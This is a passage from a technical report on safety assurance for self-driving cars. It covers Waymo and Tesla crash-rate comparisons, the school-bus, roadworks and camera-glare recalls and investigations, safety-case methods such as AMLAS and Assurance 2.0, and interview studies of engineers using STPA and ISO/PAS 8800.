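Chance is then a smaller worry than the choice of human drivers to compare with Waymo. The national rate includes country roads, old cars and drunk drivers, while Waymo runs a modern fleet in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A fair comparison needs human crashes from the same cities and types of road. Human drivers may never report a scraped bumper to the police, whereas US rules require Waymo to report crashes to NHTSA, so comparing minor crashes can make human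 drivers look safer than they are. Even a well-matched comparison would average over many software releases, with the newest contributing only a small share of the miles.

Tesla's Robotaxis have driven far fewer miles without supervision, nearly 2 million by October 2026. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 150 per 100 million miles, more than 130 times the US average. That is too few miles to tell from deaths whether the Robotaxis are very safe or very dangerous.

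The supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) has far more users, but drivers are supposed to correct the software, so a low crash rate may reflect good software or attentive drivers. Tesla's customers also choose when to switch FSD on. If they prefer it on easy roads, a comparison with their manual driving will favour the software.

Counting the crashes is also difficult. In its investigation of FSD, NHTSA found that Tesla could not identify crashes uniformly because of limits in its internal data and labelling, and believes this may have led to under-reporting in part of the period. In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by driving mode and vehicle model. An analyst could use these figures to calculate crash rates, but would still have to match road types and drivers when comparing rates.

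For its investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on during the crash or at any time in the 15 seconds before it. The count therefore includes crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment because the software had failed, but it may also include crashes that the driver caused by overriding the software. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports one fatal crash in which the driver had taken over. The count does not distinguish between these cases, so investigators have to examine the logs of each crash.

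These crash rates measure whole systems, not neural planners alone. Waymo's rate reflects its modular end-to-end model together with the extra sensors, maps, path checker and remote staff that support it. Tesla relies on an end-to-end model and cameras, with far fewer such safeguards, but in most of its cars the driver is the fallback. A developer who copied either company's planner without the rest of the system could not assume the same crash rate.

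### A release that changed behaviour around school buses

In many places, including Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives an unusually precise account of the cause.

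Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. Earlier releases had this feature without causing the problem, but the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and between 25 September and 14 November Waymo's cars received 12 citations connected to the fault. None of the cars hit anyone.

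The release shows the weakness of carrying evidence forward. Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles before August without an instance of this fault. For school buses, k was effectively infinite, even though the total death rate may hardly have changed. Replay could have exposed the problem if the recordings had included enough stopped school buses and engineers had checked whether the car remained stopped.

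The cause would have fitted easily into STPA, as a command to remain stopped that ends too soon because the process model wrongly shows the car as being in the way. UniSTPA uses a similar chain from a wrong prediction to an unsafe manoeuvre. A HAZOP would reach the behaviour through the guide word "early", but an analyst would have to connect the early start with the rule about priority vehicles. An FMEA of the prediction component might contain the row "wrong intention predicted" without mentioning school buses, because the prediction becomes dangerous only in combination with the other feature.

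Any of these analyses would have needed an update when Waymo changed the prediction method. In a modular system, engineers can at least ask which functions use the predictions. Retraining a monolithic model could produce the same behaviour without giving the analyst a named feature or changed component to examine.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The correction prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over not obstructing other vehicles. The incidents continued, and by early January 2026 the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes during the school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

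The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

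The car was running Waymo's fifth-generation system almost two months after the company finished installing the correction. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the exact release, but the cause was clearly different from the one in the recall, because the car stopped and waited for an answer. An analysis limited to the onboard software could not have found it. In STPA, the remote assistant is another controller, and "gives permission to proceed while the stop arm is out" is an unsafe control action. The analyst would then ask what the assistant could see and how much time they had to answer. One possible requirement is that the car not drive on after a single "No" from the assistant if its own sensors detect an extended stop arm.

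On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, so the update did not solve the whole problem. It may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's earlier evaluation continued for almost a year after the correction. Comparing the rates would require the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

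### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to warn drivers when it cannot see properly. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had found nine such crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported that NHTSA was also looking at six more incidents that might be related and separately investigating 58 traffic violations, such as running red lights.

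Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog impairs the cameras and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes of this type, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

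Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla later announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the problem of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

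The link between these crashes and end-to-end driving is uncertain. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which FSD version each car was running and which visibility updates it had. The investigation covers both FSD Beta and the later FSD Supervised, and Tesla first released an end-to-end version to customers in early 2024. The car in the fatal crash therefore probably had the older, largely hand-written planner, which makes the crash weak evidence about neural planners, though it is still good evidence about cameras and driver warnings.

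Almost any hazard analysis would have listed the cause. An FMEA would include a blinded camera, and low sun is a standard triggering condition in a SOTIF analysis. BYD's engineers listed strong backlight among the causes of a missing steering command. Tesla had evidently considered the hazard too, since it built a system to detect it.

The analysis also had to cover how that system could fail. If a monitor uses the same cameras as the planner, glare that keeps the planner from detecting the car ahead may also keep the monitor from recognising the glare. This is a common-cause failure, and the crashes in which FSD missed both the poor visibility and the vehicle ahead are consistent with it. STPA would add the driver, who needs the warning as feedback. A warning one second before impact gives the driver no realistic chance to react, so the analyst would have to derive a minimum warning time.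 In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the time from the first appearance of the glare or dust to its detection, and from detection to the alert.

### The roadworks recall and what followed

Waymo's recall over closed motorway lanes began with events in Phoenix and continued after the company updated its software. NHTSA has the company's account of the spring events, and Rivers describes the November filing.

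| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or roadworks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts motorway driving until it has improved how the fleet learns of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts motorway driving again, updates the software from 16 June and begins to resume service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | |
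| 9 November | 3 | California bans Waymo from its motorways from 11 November, and Waymo suspends motorway trips in its other markets |

The June update was meant to improve recognition of roadworks, give them a higher priority than other motorway hazards and slow the car if it might already be in them. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. These measures address both explanations in the recall report, but cars entered roadworks at least 11 more times afterwards. The filings omit motorway mileage and the number of closures the cars met, so an outsider cannot tell how much the update reduced the problem, if at all.

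The mileage formula also assumes that events are independent, but the entries cluster by date. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, all seven in May happened on one day, and three happened on 9 November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these events are not independent. If serious crashes cluster in the same way, a long period without one is weaker evidence of safety than 3/r suggests. A fleet might drive 272 million miles safely because it has not yet met a road layout that every car in it would mishandle.

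Any of the methods could have listed this hazard, and STPA or UniSTPA could also have listed a wrong priority as its cause. But Waymo could not have used even a correct list to determine whether the June update worked. It needed closed-loop tests with many unfamiliar closures, or a count of failures per closure after it resumed service.

By late November, Waymo had no final remedy. Its recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and for now the company keeps them off motorways. In ISO 21448 terms, it has removed the triggering condition from the operational design domain (ODD). This reliably prevents the hazard on motorways without requiring Waymo to explain what the network got wrong, but the vehicles can still encounter closed lanes on ordinary streets.

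None of the construction-zone entries reported in the November recall led to a collision or an injury, so a study of serious crashes would have counted all these drives as safe. But Paoletto reports that California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's motorway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

### What a good average can hide

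Critics of crash-rate arguments object that a fleet with an excellent average can still drive negligently in particular situations. A human driver who passes a school bus while children are boarding cannot defend the act by pointing to years without an accident. The average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of which injures a road worker, and an automated fleet has five over the same distance, three of which injure road workers. The fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes but three times as many that injure road workers.

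On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and notes that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. An investigator has to consider these circumstances to judge whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly on that street, because Waymo's crash rate in the rest of the country does not help answer that question.

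The reply to the objection is that a lower average injury rate means fewer people are hurt. If robotaxis cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, taking them off the road for every unlawful manoeuvre would send passengers back to drivers who hurt more people. Human drivers also break these rules. On the January morning in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, and one of them followed the Waymo car. Campus Safety reports that Waymo defended its overall safety record when it announced the school-bus recall.

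This reply is strong when the choice is between the whole fleet and no fleet, but much weaker when the developer can correct or avoid the dangerous behaviour and keep the rest of the benefit, as Waymo did by taking its cars off motorways. Waymo's decision on school buses also supports the objection. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, then decided to issue a recall even though no collision had occurred.

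Separate crash rates for children, cyclists or road workers could in principle show whether risk has shifted onto one of these groups, but measuring them takes a very large number of miles. If road workers account for 1% of deaths, a developer would need about 27 billion miles without a road worker's death to show that the risk to road workers is no higher than with human drivers. The fleet that drives 150 million miles a year would need about 180 years to cover that distance. Counting how many closed lanes the cars enter per thousand encountered would reveal a problem within weeks, provided that the hazard analysis had identified closed lanes as something to count.

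## Company safety cases and interviews with safety engineers

In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its hazard analyses, test results and measurements, such as how often its cars enter closed lanes, together show that the car is safe enough to release. Published methods, company documents and interviews with engineers give some idea of how developers build safety cases for learned driving software.

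### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on motorways". An argument divides the claim into narrower ones until engineers can support each with evidence, such as a test log. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that also records the context and assumptions behind each claim.

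A well-organized tree can still contain a bad argument. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 white paper by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, on the limits of this notation. The notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient, and teams sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed the Assurance 2.0 framework to correct this with defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. Developers must look for defeaters and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The framework also limits arguments to five kinds of step, illustrated here with the roadworks.

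| Step | What it does | Roadworks example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes an abstract claim specific | "Safe at roadworks" becomes "leaves the closed lane or stops before the first cone" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "The released car does this" becomes "the tested software version does this" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Separate claims for cones, barrels and barriers |
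| Calculation | Derives a claim from numbers | 300 random closures without a failure mean a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a document or measurement | The log of the 300 test drives |

Most of these steps need a side claim to justify them. The decomposition is valid only if road crews use no other markers, so a worker waving a flag is a defeater. The developer could test closures with flags, remove them from the ODD or accept the risk. A defeater for the calculation is that the simulated closures may not resemble real ones.

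A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows why developers should look for defeaters before release. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. Nouri summarises the investigation, which found no hardware or software failure. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, wrongly placed the impact at its side, and moved forward with the person underneath when it should have stopped in its lane. The possibility that someone is under the car is a defeater for a seemingly sensible claim such as "after a collision, the car moves out of traffic".

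The word "acceptably" in the top claim also needs a definition. Nouri cites an argument by Philip Koopman and William Widen that neither of the usual definitions is adequate. Defining it as "absence of unreasonable risk" leaves out situations that require moral judgement and may allow a developer to shift risk onto other road users. Defining it as "positive risk balance" requires a comparison with human drivers, and choosing which drivers to compare against is difficult.

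### What AMLAS takes for granted

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the safety case of a single learned component. Paterson and colleagues divide it into six stages, which developers work through alongside normal development:

1. Describe the component, its surroundings and its safety requirements.
2. Translate these into measurable requirements for the model.
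3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Test the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that the component still meets its safety requirements inside the complete system.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a tree with blanks for the project's details. If the tests in stage 5 reveal a weakness, such as poor performance in fog, the developers can return to stage 2 to change the requirement and to stage 3 to collect more data.

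In stage 2, developers must support the claim that the model meets its measurable requirements and the separate claim that these requirements correctly express the original safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues use the same stop-sign detector as Hawkins's example for ISO/PAS 8800, with a required score of 0.90 and a permitted position error of 1.2 metres. They propose calculating distances from the images to show that a bounding box that scores below 0.90 is also more than 1.2 metres off. But safety depends on the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 metres off scores below 0.90. Otherwise, the detector could achieve the required score and still misplace a sign by more than 1.2 metres.

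The same claim is harder to support for an end-to-end planner, because the developer would have to show that a good driving score means the car leaves closed lanes. One planner averaged 96.5 on the Bench2Drive benchmark but failed 22 of 220 routes in one run.

Stage 3 of AMLAS requires data to be accurate, complete, balanced between classes, and relevant to the place where the car will drive. Paterson and colleagues point out that the examples most important for safety are often the hardest to obtain. Accuracy is not enough for a planner trained by imitation, because an accurately recorded late lane change is still a bad example to learn from.

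AMLAS begins with safety requirements that a hazard analysis has already assigned to the component. Its first pattern lists the correctness of those requirements as an assumption, so an assessor can at least see where to look. For a stop-sign detector, this assumption is fairly small, because other engineers have already analysed what the whole car should do. For an end-to-end model, it covers nearly the whole hazard analysis. If nobody has identified closed lanes as a hazard, a team could complete all six stages of AMLAS without mentioning them.

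AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning that ends before release. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models. Vision-language-action models and planners trained by reinforcement learning therefore fall outside its main focus. Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS for requiring a lot of manual work with little software support.

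### A safety case for Wayve's driving model

Chen and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a Wayve system in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task. Six of the seven researchers work at the University of Warwick. The seventh, Eric Barbier, is a functional safety expert at Wayve, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the company.

The argument replaces its initial claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that these requirements are complete and correct. The whole case depends on this side claim, just as AMLAS depends on its assumption about the safety requirements.

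The researchers then divide the work into three phases with a total of fifteen steps.

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | Elicitation, analysis, specification, checking, management |
| Verification and validation | Analysis of what to test, planning, design of test cases, setting up the test environment, running the tests, closing the test cycle |
| After release | Monitoring, incident handling, change management, updates and maintenance |

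The researchers examine each step through six factors from factory quality control, known as 5M1E. The factors are man (the people involved), machine (their tools), material (datasets, requirements and test results), method, environment (the organisation and its policies) and measurement. Measurement is used to evaluate each of the other five, so every step has five subcases and five more that check them. The 15 steps therefore have 150 subcases, not counting defeaters. The researchers built spreadsheets to manage the subcases and plan software that will turn the spreadsheets into diagrams.

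A safety case can have many subcases and still be incomplete. In the paper's example, two of the five requirements steps are marked "N/A" because other steps already cover them. The framework also includes component development in requirements engineering instead of giving it a separate phase. This may work for a brake controller that engineers build to a specification, but an end-to-end model's behaviour comes from training, so the choice of reward formula or training objective deserves its own place in the argument.

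The paper shows only three parts of the case:

- The materials for the requirements phase include documents that define the ODD and the car's behaviour, a list that traces each requirement to its source, and change logs. Reviews and audits check them.
- For the people who test the system, the evidence is their CVs, together with reports confirming that they are suitably qualified and experienced.
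- The methods used after release include fleet monitoring, incident analysis with STPA or similar techniques, and a new HARA to assess changes. Auditors check these methods against ISO/TS 5083 and a cybersecurity standard.

These parts concern how the company works more than how the car drives. A well-qualified test manager can still leave barrels out of the tests, and an audit can confirm that the company has a procedure for retesting updates without establishing that the latest update passed. The closest link to driving behaviour is a score for the training and test data, which engineers calculate with a method called OASISS. The framework allows for direct evidence, because results from tests at lane closures would count as material for the step of running the tests. But the three published parts only name the kinds of document Wayve would need and contain no test results.

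The worked tables also have columns for claims and evidence but none for defeaters, the feature that most clearly separates Assurance 2.0 from older methods. A reader therefore cannot tell which doubts about AV2.0 its developers considered or how they answered them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative criteria for judging evidence are insufficient for complex evidence, and they want to develop numerical measures of confidence.

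### Stated methods and disclosed evidence

A company that describes its safety process has stated a method, but it has disclosed evidence only if outsiders can use the information to check whether the method works. For example, the share of dangerous paths that an onboard checker caught in a test would be evidence, while a description of what the checker does is only a stated method.

In December 2025, Waymo described three connected systems: the Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates situations for training and testing, and the Critic evaluates the driving and looks for weaknesses. According to the programme of the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, the Critic measures performance against safety requirements. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published its description to build trust after several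 deadly incidents involving pets. In its announcement of a new simulator model, Waymo (2026) gives the example of a vehicle driving the wrong way, where the simulation begins with a real event and continues with artificial camera and lidar images.

The Driver, Simulator and Critic all use the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because the systems can improve together, but it is also a possible common cause of failure. If the foundation model represents an unusual barrier poorly, the Driver may misinterpret it, the Simulator may simulate it inaccurately and the Critic may not detect either error. Waymo could address this defeater by having people, or a separately developed model, judge a sample of real closures.

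Waymo has also disclosed evidence about results, mainly in its crash record and recall reports. The crash record supports a claim about the whole service but does not show how well the Critic detects a particular hazard. The recall reports are more specific, and some of their evidence is unfavourable. Waymo's cars entered roadworks at least 11 more times after the June 2026 update, so testing before that release did not prevent the hazard.

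The table compares methods with evidence that outsiders can examine. The entries for Mobileye, Nvidia and Tesla each concern one safety mechanism or model, not a complete safety case.

| Company | Stated method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driver, Simulator and Critic, with a separate onboard check of each path | Crash record and recall reports |
| Wayve | Assurance 2.0 with at least 150 subcases | Types of document for three parts of the case |
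| Mobileye | RSS, formal rules for safe distances | A proof that depends on assumptions about how hard other cars brake |
| Nvidia | Alpamayo, a model trained to make its written reasoning agree with its path | In one scene, the path stayed the same when outside researchers replaced the reasoning |
| Tesla | Cameras and a system that detects when they cannot see properly | NHTSA reviewed nine crashes in which the system missed the problem or warned too late |

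The evidence in the last two rows came from people outside the companies. This matters for a safety case because a developer has little commercial reason to publish the strongest defeater it knows of. A regulator can demand the data, and independent researchers can test a model if its developer lets them run it.

### The dispute over end-to-end learning

Engineers disagree about whether a convincing safety case for an end-to-end model is possible. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* collects views from specialists around a 2025 conference in Vienna. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the end-to-end approach "seductive" for companies but "dangerous for safety". The approach removes much of the work of labelling objects and writing code between modules, so a company can get the first 90% of driving working with much less effort. But the remaining 10%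 includes most of the situations that a safety case has to cover.

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, expects end-to-end systems to work well in normal conditions but fail when a scene does not match the patterns in their training. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden, a Swedish centre for applied AI, says it becomes nearly impossible to find where something went wrong, because engineers cannot easily tell which part of the data caused the failure. He also expects a single large network to learn more shortcuts than a set of small ones with narrower tasks.

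Developers reply that hand-designed systems also struggle with unusual situations. Waymo (2026) argues that data should determine what is relevant in a scene, rather than "brittle human priors", the assumptions that engineers build in beforehand. A conventional perception stage that has categories for cones and barrels but not for flares may pass nothing about a row of burning flares to the planner, whereas an end-to-end model can still use the pixels that show them. Peter Schaefer, an executive at the chip maker Infineon, told the Vienna conference that he was convinced end-to-end AI would make Levels 4 and 5 possible, but that nobody could trust its output blindly.

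The two sides disagree about whether fixed interfaces lose important information more often than learned shortcuts mislead the planner. There is some evidence for each side. The end-to-end model TFv6 was much less successful on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes than on its familiar ones, as Cummings would expect. But Waymo's school-bus fault involved a rule about not blocking priority vehicles, so hand-written rules can fail in rare situations too. To settle the question, researchers would need to train both designs on the same recordings, give them the same sensors and test them in the same unfamiliar scenes.

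Some of the evidence in this debate is weak. Cummings pointed to videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic and suspected that Waymo had begun using end-to-end learning in a few cars, but the videos alone cannot confirm this. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai warned about competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems, saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate and a car cannot click "refresh" after a mistake. The warning is reasonable, but it also serves Waymo's commercial interests, since its rivals hope to catch up with simpler systems.

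Other companies combine the two designs. At the Vienna conference, Mathias Pillin of the car supplier Bosch rejected the view that an end-to-end model must be monolithic to work well. Bosch's modular design has stages for perception, fusion of sensor data, and planning, and training also adapts the interfaces between them. Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no clear answer when someone in the audience asked how well people could interpret those interfaces.

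Koopman wants a layer between the stages where people can "wiretap" what passes through. To support a claim about the path, engineers would also need experiments like those on SparseDrive to show that the planner uses what they read there, which is crucial for the safety case.

Koopman and Waymo also disagree on how much old evidence should count. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi with end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who carried over its old safety data would be making a suspect claim. The factor k, which sets how many old miles still count after retraining, addresses the same problem. Koopman's statement implies a very high k unless the developer proves otherwise. A company that changed one module at a time and replayed old drives after each change could argue for a lower k.

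### STPA between car makers and suppliers

Interviews can reveal where engineers have trouble following the process that company documents describe. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed 14 safety experts from Swedish industry about using STPA when a car maker and its suppliers develop a system together. The experts had an average of 12 years' experience in safety. Each interview lasted one to two hours and combined fixed questions with open discussion. Two of the three researchers worked at Volvo Cars.

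| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Car makers and suppliers do not share all technical details | 12 of 14 |
| A subsystem supplier does not receive the definition of the whole function | 12 of 14 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios | 8 of 14 |
| A supplier has only the requirements and information for its own part | 11 of 14 |

This is a problem for ordinary STPA, which begins with the hazards of the whole vehicle and a diagram of every controller involved. The researchers propose Sub-STPA, in which the car maker analyses the whole vehicle and gives each supplier safety requirements. The supplier starts from those requirements and diagrams only its own part of the system. In their example, this reduces the diagram for a camera system from eight elements to two, and they estimate that the full version would take about four times the effort.

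Eleven of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. The researchers hid which of the two methods was their own and used recorded explanations so that the interviewer's tone would not influence the answers. Even if the experts were a random sample, the share of all safety engineers who prefer Sub-STPA could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. They were not randomly sampled, because the researchers recruited them through professional communities and LinkedIn. Their preference also doesn't show that Sub-STPA finds the important hazards. A supplier that draws only its own part could miss a conflict between two subsystems, such as BYD's example of steering and stability control working against each other. The car maker would then have to find it.

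The study did not cover end-to-end models, but secrecy between companies would affect them strongly. A supplier of a complete driving model receives a requirement such as "leave the closed lane", which covers nearly the whole driving task. The supplier has the training recordings, while the car maker chooses the ODD, the brakes and how the car alerts its driver. To trace a failure at roadworks to missing recordings of barrels, the two companies would have to share information that 12 of the 14 experts said companies do not fully share.

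### ISO/PAS 8800 in daily work

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis written with IBM, examines how companies use ISO/PAS 8800 about a year and a half after its publication. The researchers interviewed 12 industry professionals about current practice, then asked six others to evaluate the thesis's proposals. Two-thirds of the first group and half of the second worked in Sweden. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and coded some transcripts separately to check their consistency. Their agreement was about 64% of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement.

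Some participants had read ISO/PAS 8800, but none described an organisation that formally applied it. The researchers suggest that companies may be reluctant to follow it because its requirements are likely to change. Companies may use other methods to manage AI safety, and 12 people cannot represent every car maker. Because most participants knew the specification only in general terms, the researchers partly relied on their experience with ISO 26262, which does not cover training data or retraining in the same way.

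Participants described a conflict between the standards and the way software teams work. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 follow a sequence from requirements to design to tests, while many teams release small changes continuously and write the documents later. One participant said programmers often build a function first, and the systems group then has to complete the analyses. A hazard analysis written after the code can still find problems, but by then changing the design is expensive, and the team may be tempted to justify what it has already built.

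Some participants said this pressure leads to shortcuts. One said of a requirement that teams ignore, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." The researchers did not inspect any company's safety documents or observe its engineers, so they could not check how common the shortcuts are. People whose job is to argue that a product complies may also hide problems from an interviewer, even when promised anonymity.

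The thesis concludes that compliance problems occur throughout development and that planning has the heaviest workload. The second conclusion has little support, because planning scores 12 points on the researchers' scale and the next four phases score 11 each, so changing one rating by a point could remove the difference. The advice to begin safety work early is still sensible, since a missing requirement for barrels is much easier to add before a team has collected its recordings and trained the model.

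The second group also discussed where AI tools could help with this work. Participants accepted the most automation for managing data, such as labelling images, and the least for turning safety goals into requirements. They all rejected full automation, mainly because a person or company has to be accountable when something goes wrong. One participant worried that a hazard analysis written by AI could read well at first glance but be technically wrong.
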